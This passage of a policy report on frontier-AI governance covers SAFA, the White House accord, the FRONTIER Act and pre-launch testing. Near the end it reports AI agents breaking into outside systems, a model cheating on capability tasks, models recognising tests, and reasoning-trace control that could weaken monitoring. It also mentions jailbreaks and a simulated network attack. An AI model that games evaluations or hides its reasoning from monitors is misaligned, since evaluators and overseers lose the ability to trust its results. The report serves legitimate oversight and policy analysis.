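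SAFA would also set the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Nobody has settled how membership would work. A small founding group can agree quickly, and Meta's chief executive had opposed the supervised version. But if Meta is left out, the first standards would not cover a company with the money to compete at the frontier, and a lab inside the scheme could lose ground to it by being careful. Outsiders have also accused the labs of forming a cartel, because the founders would write the threshold while leaving rivals out.

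The reported candidates for chief executive, chair and other posts come from both parties. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. The companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界. They had not formally approached every candidate, and some may no longer be under consideration.

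The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who runs the model-testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both have the expertise that the case for a private body relies on, but also obvious conflicts of interest. Barnes would advise a body that might certify METR, and Christiano has ties to one of the founders and to the government's testers.

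SAFA's enforcement powers are the largest gap in the plan because, as Stan notes, nobody has set them out. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers need other tools to change how companies behave. She wants a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix the faults and a clear division of responsibility. SAFA's incident rules might provide the first, but none of the reports mentions a duty to fix anything.

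If a model broke into a simulated company network on day 12 of a 30-day review under SAFA, a certified tester might find the problem and tell the lab. The tester might also have to tell SAFA, depending on whether "incident" covers failed tests or only harm outside the laboratory. The lab could then add a safeguard, wait or launch on schedule. If it launched, SAFA could perhaps criticise or expel it, but the founders would have to be willing to do this to one another.

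Musk has suggested a simpler arrangement in which rivals test one another's models before release. He named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, along with "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Rivals have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, so they would be less likely than a paid auditor to overlook one. But they would also have a motive to exaggerate what they found, and each lab would have to let its competitors study an unreleased product.

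### The Frontier Model Forum

The three founders already have an industry body. They set up the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. According to Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse*, a company had to develop frontier models and make a general commitment to safety to join. The Forum's founding definition covered models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition excludes a model that only equals the best one on the market. A loose definition is workable for an association, but SAFA would need benchmarks because it would decide which models need testing.

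The Forum's most practical work is sharing information among its members. In March 2025 it announced that they had signed an agreement to share what they learn about weaknesses in their models, attempts to attack or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A lab that discovers a new jailbreak can warn competitors whose models may have the same flaw. This helps each lab defend itself, but customers and governments don't learn from it whether a particular model is fit for release.

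SAFA's founders reportedly want a body with more capacity to act, which could take a direct part in testing and evaluation. Testing models would clearly distinguish SAFA from the Forum. If the working group decides against it, the main additions would be certified auditors and common rules for reporting incidents, and perhaps the Forum could take on both. One possible reason for a separate body is independence, since the Forum exists to serve its members and an auditor's certificate would be more credible from a body with its own leadership. The founders may also find it easier to agree among three companies than to persuade every member of the Forum.

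According to 李, one person who had worked on the Forum doubted that such organisations solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution.

### The White House accord

Five days after the news about SAFA, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The accord includes Meta and xAI, which are not among SAFA's founders. Microsoft, which helped found the Forum, did not sign.

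The text fits on one page and makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models commits to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
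2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors. It makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Large companies check their financial accounts in a similar way, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. But the law requires listed companies to be audited, accounting standards define what the auditor looks for, and investors can read the result. The accord does not require publication, define a frontier model or say who qualifies as an auditor. Wheeler (2026) writes in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their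 own oversight.

The third layer is also narrower than a pre-launch review, because the auditor assesses the company's controls rather than testing the model. If a lab's monitoring correctly detected that a model could break into networks, the auditor could report that the monitoring worked, but the lab would still decide whether to release the model.

The second and fourth layers address a failure that was in the news that day. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such a warning should reach a committee of independent directors, who can overrule executives. In the day-12 case, this committee is the only body in either plan that could clearly stop the launch. How far it would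 use that authority depends partly on who can remove its members, which the accord does not address.

A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty under it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reported that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Mascellino notes that the document creates no new regulatory requirements.

One of his reasons for leaving the companies to police themselves was that frontier models are so complex that outsiders find it "very hard" to get into them. This is the expertise argument again. It supports using the labs' engineers, but it does not show that those engineers should answer only to the labs, since a supervised SRO would use the same people.

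He also gave self-interest as a reason: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (quoted in Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Self-interest is a good reason to expect companies to guard against ordinary failures that would drive customers away, but a weaker one to expect them to guard against a catastrophe too large for them to pay for.

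Trump also said that the companies would be "policing each other", but the accord gives no company a right to inspect another. It only commits the companies to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. He pointed to the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with people who misuse models, but these agencies would mostly act after the misuse.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological change had made the recommendations of an earlier House task force obsolete and that agreement among legislators was "elusive". On this view, a voluntary document has a practical advantage because the companies can revise it at their next meeting. They can also weaken it there without a supervisor's approval.

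The Cato Institute shares the administration's preference for light regulation but was not fully satisfied either. Londono called the accord a positive step in many ways but wrote that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. SAFA could fill at least two gaps in the text. It plans to set qualifications for auditors, which the accord's third layer needs, and benchmarks for deciding which models are frontier models. Meta, xAI and Nvidia would not have to use either, so the same accord could mean a demanding audit at one company and a superficial one at another.

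The signatories did leave room for a law, writing that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the accord as a start. Sacks treated it as an accomplishment, announcing that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The case for private standards as a route to binding ones depends on Amodei and Zuckerberg being right.

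### How much of Hassabis's plan is left

SAFA keeps parts of two functions from Hassabis's plan: sharing models before launch and testing them. The accord keeps less, because its outside auditor does not have to examine the model.

| Function | Hassabis's plan | SAFA, as reported | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a model before launch | With the body, up to 30 days ahead | With third-party testers; no reported notice period | Not required |
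| Testing for dangerous abilities | By the body, with federal agencies | By third parties; SAFA's own role undecided | By the company; outsiders audit its controls |
| Blocking a launch | Yes, once the tests have proved reliable | No reported power | No outside power; left to the company and its board |
| Slowing development | Possible in a serious situation | Not among the reported functions | Absent |

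On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him, according to The Straits Times. Yet seventeen days later Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google all signed an accord that does not mention pace. Trump had dismissed the warnings about AI as "hoaxes", so a document that needed his signature was unlikely to include a slowdown.

SAFA's founders could add the function themselves, without his signature. They would first need a way to see inside one another's labs. Amodei proposed that companies give outside teams "employee-like access" to check whether a lab was keeping its commitments. Such access goes well beyond testing a finished model, and it is not among SAFA's reported functions.

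## The case for a public regulator and the case for no gatekeeper

Under both SAFA and the White House accord, the company that built a model decides whether to launch it. Tom Wheeler, who ran the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, objects in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that labs need to consider the public interest when making their decisions.

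A lab's interest in launching a model can differ widely from the public's. Suppose a launch would earn a lab $500 million but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the public would be better off if the lab waited, unless the model's users gain far more than they pay for it. But a lab worth $50 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, and launching looks like an excellent decision to the lab. A board of rival labs would not reliably stop such a launch, since every member expects to bring its own model to the board within months.

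Another argument for a public regulator concerns who has the right to take such a risk, since voters can remove a government but have no say over a lab's directors. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) accepts this argument and adds that the pace of AI development should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". It also lists things that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence and the government's expertise in defending against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A private tester may need classified facts to judge whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent.

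### What OpenAI and Anthropic would give to government

OpenAI proposes building the public regulator out of CAISI. Congress would make the unit permanent and fund it, and its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another Cabinet-level official. CAISI could hire quickly and pay competitively under special rules like those Congress gave the semiconductor programme CHIPS for America. It would also get access to classified computers.

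Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a launch. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

If CAISI reviewed the model that breaks into a simulated company network on day 12, it would report the break-in and recommend a safeguard, but the lab could still launch on day 30. The lab would have to launch with the government's finding on the public record, though. That could worry customers and insurers, and it would be awkward evidence in a later lawsuit. Google's confidential audits would put much less pressure on the lab.

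The blueprint also sets a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of people or hardware, the developer could launch without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore concluded that the requirement is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. Suppose the deadline were 30 days, each evaluation took 20 days, and CAISI could handle one model at a time. If three labs submitted models on the same day, CAISI would finish only one review by the deadline, and the other two models could be released without a completed review. A Congress that disliked the rule could also weaken it just by cutting CAISI's budget.

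OpenAI does try to cover what happens before a launch. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine highly capable models in internal use and measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. CAISI would have no power to slow development, but it would pass what it learned to policymakers so that they could decide whether development was moving too fast.

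Anthropic was willing to give government more authority, including the power to block an unsafe release, and in July Amodei wanted an agency like the one for aviation. Aviation regulators must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. An equivalent AI agency would have to approve a model before its release, but aviation regulators can rely on decades of crash data and engineering standards, which testers of frontier models lack.

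Supporters of an SRO reply that a public agency will lose its engineers to the labs and write its rules too slowly. OpenAI's proposed special hiring rules would address the loss of engineers if Congress passed them. Some members of Congress have shown interest in a stronger CAISI. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding. Congress must still appropriate the money.

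Their warning about presidential control is a serious objection to OpenAI's plan, which places CAISI directly under a Cabinet member. A supervised SRO would only partly avoid the problem, because its supervisor would answer to the same president.

### What public law already requires

Some binding rules already exist, mostly at the state level. The dates and penalties below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) for California and New York, and from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for Illinois. The information on the EU's powers comes from The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

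| Law | Applies from | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audits of large frontier developers |
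| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The duties listed for the three states require labs to disclose, report and submit to audits, but do not require a model to pass a test before launch. In the day-12 case, a state regulator might learn that a lab had ignored its own framework, but probably only after the model was on sale.

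The Commission can go further and keep a model off the European market. It could not stop the lab from launching in the United States or using the model internally, so this power protects Americans only if the lab would rather fix the model than lose European customers. Still, the AI Act weakens one common argument for an SRO, that only an industry body could exercise this kind of authority, because a public regulator now has it. It is unclear whether the Commission has enough engineers to use that authority well.

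OpenAI wants to turn the state rules into federal law and then override the states on the same risks, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A single national rule would save companies from answering to several state regulators. It would also replace laws that states have already passed with whatever Congress could agree on, so it is worthwhile only if the federal rule is at least as strong.

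### Warner's blocked bill and the FRONTIER Act

On 29 September, the day Trump signed the accord with the six companies, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*). Warner promised to keep trying. The defeat is weak evidence of how a full vote would go, because the other 98 senators never had to take a position.

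Warner had published a version of his legislation in July, though the September version may have differed. The July text (Senator Warner's office, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The Commerce Secretary would have 90 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, the law firm King & Spalding's analysis of a bill with the same board and definition, called the scheme a mandatory checkpoint without formal licensing. After testing, the director of the National Security Agency would share guidance, and the developer would decide what to do with it.

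The FRONTIER Act is a separate House bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader discussion draft that also covered workforce training and AI literacy.

OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act is partial. On 15 September Lehane endorsed the Act's outside audits, the first time the company had backed such a mandate at federal level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Five days earlier, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI also wanted evaluation gates before deployment, which the Act does not include.

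It relies on continuous outside assessment instead. Representative Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties for companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations:

- Every frontier developer publishes a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and reports serious safety incidents.
- A large developer also publishes and follows a safety framework, and pays for a yearly independent audit. This tier starts at revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years.
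- A very large developer must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that the Commerce Department licenses and that can see its unredacted records at any time. This tier starts at revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period.

The assessor judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If the assessor finds that such a risk is present or impending, it must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

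The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The lab could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds by any other route, which would make it harder to repeat the improvised restrictions of June.

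No SRO plan describes a power to stop development in this much detail, but the power is better suited to an emergency than to a coordinated slowdown, because each order needs a finding about a particular model. Officials could not use it if they thought the whole field was moving too fast but no single model posed an imminent danger. A model that broke into one simulated network on day 12 might not qualify either, because someone would have to show that it threatened more than $1 billion of real damage.

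SRO supporters can fairly say that the bill borrows half of their idea, because the assessors would be private firms. But it rejects the other half by requiring assessors to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry and giving the labs no role in governing them. Unlike credit-rating agencies before 2008, assessors under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could lose their licences if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless they had identified the fault and the lab had failed to fix it.

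The bill also supports the complaint that public rules move slowly. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and any change to the size thresholds would take effect at least 180 days after publication. Assessors could update their own methods faster, and could lose their licences for using obsolete ones.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed this clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws. State attorneys general could still help enforce the federal rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked for improvements.

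Neither Warner's bill nor the FRONTIER Act has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent its bill to two committees the day it was introduced. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models during tests. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

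Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that senators were also negotiating a third bill. It would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. This bill came closest to the public gate that Anthropic had described. By the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

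### Cato's warning about copying FINRA

The Cato Institute accepts that frontier models pose real cyber and biological risks and that existing agencies are poorly equipped to judge them. But it objects that a body modelled on FINRA would slowly turn into the federal bureaucracy it was supposed to replace.

It bases this prediction on the history of securities regulation. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left much of the regulation to the stock exchanges, and William O. Douglas, a later SEC chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. A second law extended the arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, which eventually led to the creation of FINRA's predecessor. But the self-regulators left gaps, and in 1975 Congress made more of their rules and penalties subject to SEC approval or review. The SEC also gained more power to change those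 rules and write its own, and it pressured the private bodies informally. Cato argues that the government no longer stays in the background as Douglas described.

An AI body would face stronger pressure in the same direction. If a lab needed the body's certificate to sell a model, one decision could cost the lab billions of dollars. Courts would expect the government to closely supervise that much private power, for constitutional reasons that a later section examines. Tight supervision would add layers of approval and appeal, which would remove much of the speed that justified using a private body. If the government loosened its control, the body would have public power without public accountability.

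Cato concludes that Congress should divide the job among several small private bodies, each testing for one kind of danger under an agency that knows the field. The body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for every evaluation. The private bodies could write tests, run them and suggest fixes. Either only a federal agency could block a launch, or a private body's decision would take effect only after a prompt review by the agency.

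In the day-12 case, the cyber body would find the break-in. It might issue a provisional certificate with a deadline for the repair, and if the lab refused, the federal agency would decide whether to stop the launch. Congress would already have set time limits for the agency's review and decided whether the lab could release the model with interim safeguards during an appeal. Hassabis's essay leaves both points open.

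Cato's proposal would divide a gatekeeper's power among several bodies, not eliminate it, so people who want no gatekeeper cannot cite Cato in support. SRO supporters have two good replies to the proposal. First, few people can test frontier models, and several bodies would compete for them when one body would be enough. Second, frontier models are general by design, so each would have to satisfy the cyber body, the biology body and any others Congress created. Cato's lighter treatment would mainly help models built for one purpose, which are rarely frontier models.

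The history is also more favourable to Thomas than Cato suggests. Cato thinks some of the federal takeover was justified. Thomas wants the supervisor to hold strong powers from the start, including the power to write a rule when the SRO fails to, so for him the 1975 reforms are closer to an example to follow than a warning. Cato's argument is a stronger objection to plans that promise both light government oversight and fast decisions.

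### The cost of waiting

Zuckerberg's objection, that even a month's delay would endanger the American lead over China, applies to any review that holds up a launch. It is strongest when it covers defence as well as sales. If a new model can find software flaws before attackers do, defenders go without it for as long as it waits to be tested.

However, a fixed review period sets a lab back less than it first appears to. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every three months and each one waits 30 days for review. Every launch comes 30 days late, but the lab trains the next model during the wait, so the delays do not add up. Its public lead over an unreviewed rival shrinks by 30 days once and then stays the same. The lead would shrink further if reviewers fell behind or if models kept failing, though review is meant to delay models that fail.

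Jensen Huang's objection predates the SRO proposals. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, the Nvidia chief accused Amodei of believing AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and argued that safe development happens in the open, where others can examine it. Huang has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build models, and Zuckerberg's company would have to submit its models for review before launch. They could still be right that a few labs might use safety rules to keep others out.

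The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI showed that having no gatekeeper was not really an option in 2026. SRO supporters can argue that companies have to choose between a gatekeeper with known rules and one that officials improvise. Opponents of any gatekeeper would need a law that stopped officials from improvising one, and the emergency clause of the FRONTIER Act only partly does this.

### Testing costs for a small lab

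Invented figures make the start-ups' complaint easier to judge. Suppose a full programme of pre-launch tests, audits and paperwork costs $20 million a year regardless of a lab's size. A large lab with annual revenue of $40 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a small lab with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. The large lab could pass the cost on to its customers without anyone noticing, but the small one might have to dismiss much of its research staff.

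If the rules exempt models below the frontier, set here at 10^26 training operations, a lab that trains only smaller models would pay nothing. A run that reaches the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million, assuming a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A company that can raise that much money for one training run can probably pay for some safety tests, although $20 million would still be a real burden.

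Tiered requirements make the jump smaller. If the small lab had spent $1 billion on AI in three years, it would count as "large" under the FRONTIER Act and need a yearly audit, but not a permanent assessor. If the audit cost $2 million, compliance would cost 2% of its revenue instead of 20%. If the lab had spent less on AI, it would only have to publish reports on its models and report incidents. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Representative Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended the bill by saying that it covered only a handful of companies and spared start-ups.

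He is mostly right about the expensive duties, but the lowest tier has no minimum revenue or spending. When a developer fine-tunes a model, the bill also counts the computing used to train the original. A start-up that cheaply adapted someone else's 10^26-operation model could therefore count as having trained a frontier model, depending on how the Commerce Department read the definition. The start-up could afford to publish a report, but it would need a lawyer to work out whether the bill required one.

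The tiers also exempt some large companies. A lab must exceed both the revenue and the spending limits to enter a higher tier. One that had raised $20 billion and spent it on research, but sold almost nothing, would avoid both the yearly audit and the permanent assessor. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, even if better methods made cheaper models just as dangerous.

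A test of ability would cover these labs, but it would also cover a small company that had built a powerful model on a modest budget, which is the kind of newcomer that start-up advocates want to protect. Hassabis's exemption for models below his benchmark scores helps small labs only while their models stay weak. As AI development becomes more efficient, a good rule about danger will more often apply to companies without much money.

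Public funding could resolve some of this. Thomas's levy on computing power would make the largest users pay most of the SRO's costs. At a rate of 0.1%, a lab that spent $10 billion on computing would pay $10 million, and one that spent $50 million would pay $50,000. The small lab would still need staff to prepare its model for testing, and a month's wait would hurt it more if it had only one product to sell.

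Open-weight developers have a further problem, because the rules may be written for closed models. If an industry body required every developer to repair a new jailbreak within 48 hours, OpenAI or Anthropic could update the model on its own servers. An open-weight developer could publish a repaired version, but it could not make anyone delete the old one, so it would fail the rule however much it spent. Warner's July definition would also be awkward for these developers, because it covers a model that someone "could" modify to become dangerous, and publishing the weights makes modification easy.

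The difference in treatment may be justified, because a dangerous model that nobody can recall is a greater risk. But closed labs also gain customers whenever a rule makes open release impractical, and an outsider may struggle to tell which reason motivated the labs that drafted it. Hassabis would give open-source developers seats on the board, and Thomas would let the supervisor reject a rule that protected incumbents. That veto would help only if the supervisor had enough engineers of its own to tell whether the labs proposed the 48-hour limit because of the danger or to benefit their business.

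## What a review before launch can and cannot find

A review body can act only on dangers that somebody has found. Supporters of pre-launch review think up to 30 days of outside testing would reveal the most serious ones while the lab can still add a safeguard or hold the model back. Critics reply that the lab's own staff may have been using the model for months by then, that some experiments take longer than 30 days, and that a test mainly measures how a model behaves during tests. The evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. Outside testers measured the abilities of new models quite well, but one of the year's worst accidents came mainly from a model that no launch review would have covered.

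### The access testers already have

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The review period therefore ends when those partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

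The length of the window was a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The final length seems to be based more on bargaining than on any estimate of how long the tests take.

CAISI was already testing models before the order. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

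Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and METR also test models by arrangement with the labs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's public launch on 9 July, summarises tests by both. METR has also studied the labs' internal use of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a command line. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked inside OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

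| Arrangement | What the lab shares | For how long | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Access to models with advanced hacking abilities | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No provision for publishing results |
| CAISI agreements | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | No announced limit | No announced terms |
| AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 | Early access, including full reasoning traces | No announced limit | OpenAI published a summary |
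| METR's test of GPT-5.6 | The model, plus other test results and incident reports | No announced limit | METR published a report, and OpenAI a summary |
| METR's risk report | The best internal models, raw reasoning traces, and private information about their use and monitoring | 16 February to 16 March | METR; labs could redact their own information or quit silently, but could not veto the report |
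| METR's Hugging Face investigation | About 1,300 agent transcripts with raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files | Six days on site | METR; OpenAI could redact non-public information |

A tester who can only send questions through an ordinary interface learns much less than one who can also read the model's reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. The trace often includes things that the answer leaves out. Testers also need a version of the model without safeguards to find out what it can do, and the finished version to find out whether the safeguards work.

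Labs take part in all of these arrangements voluntarily. METR says it therefore needs good relations with the companies, so it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a regulator would want them.

### What outsiders found in GPT-5.6

The failed test on day 12 in the earlier examples closely resembles a real one. Before the launch of GPT-5.6, AISI tested Sol, the strongest model in the family, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had completed it in 2 of 10. On a similar network with extra defences, Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three attempts but never finished. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small business networks with weak security, if someone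 had already given it access to the network and told it to attack.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that Sol fell below its highest risk level because the model had not produced complete attacks on well-defended software, and that Sol's new safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This position is reasonable, and it shows how hard it would be to set a pass mark. A rule against any model that can finish the simulation would have stopped both Sol and GPT-5.5, which was already on the market. A rule based on how often the model succeeds would need far more attempts, because seven successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

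Irregular, a security company, tested Sol on current software and hardware instead of simulations. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and found previously unknown flaws, including one that let read-only users of a widely used database change and delete its data. Pre-launch testing can help defenders directly if the testers pass on what they find.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Sol with its biological content filters switched off, as well as a version without guardrails. The best configuration scored 68.3% on a test of advanced biology, compared with 59.7% for GPT-5.5. SecureBio judged that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, though it still had weaknesses in judgement and communication.

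METR had more trouble measuring Sol's abilities. It estimates how long a software task would take a human, then measures how reliably a model can complete tasks of that length. Sol cheated so often that, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, its result was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider the result a robust measure of the model's abilities. Under a limit of, say, 100 hours, the same model would have passed or failed depending on how METR scored the cheating.

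Rival labs have also tested each other's models, as Musk now proposes. In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a factual accuracy test, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. This showed that competitors will publish unflattering findings about each other. But all the models were already public, so neither lab had to show a rival an unreleased product, and no launch depended on the results.

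### Has a review ever delayed a launch?

There appears to be no documented case of an outside test result delaying the launch of a frontier model. GPT-5.6 comes closest. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and released the model to the public 13 days later. But officials had asked for the restriction before CAISI's further tests, and nobody has published a finding that would explain the wait.

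In 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model twice within four weeks, according to Particle News' *OpenAI indefinitely delays open weight model launch*. Sam Altman said the company needed more time to review high-risk areas. This supports testing before launch, but OpenAI was running the tests itself.

In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, either publicly or inside the company. Anthropic launched a later version that May and said it had fixed the underlying problem. Apollo's advice could make a difference because Apollo saw the model while training was still under way. If a review body had received only the finished model, Anthropic would have had less room to change it.

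Even thorough testing before launch missed the jailbreak of Fable 5. CAISI later tested the replacement safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. This later testing was easier because the testers knew which technique the safeguards had to stop. Anthropic has since promised to give the government wider access before launch and help from its own technical staff, GovConWire reported.

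### Why a good result can mislead

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo found that 16% of samples of Sol's reasoning mentioned a test of the model's alignment, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, but could not tell whether Sol noticed tests less often or just mentioned them less. In one set of tests, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples, so recognising a test may not be enough to work out how to pass it.

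OpenAI also measured whether Sol could follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning traces of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Both rates are very low, so the traces are still useful evidence. But if the success rate keeps rising, testers will eventually no longer be able to trust them.

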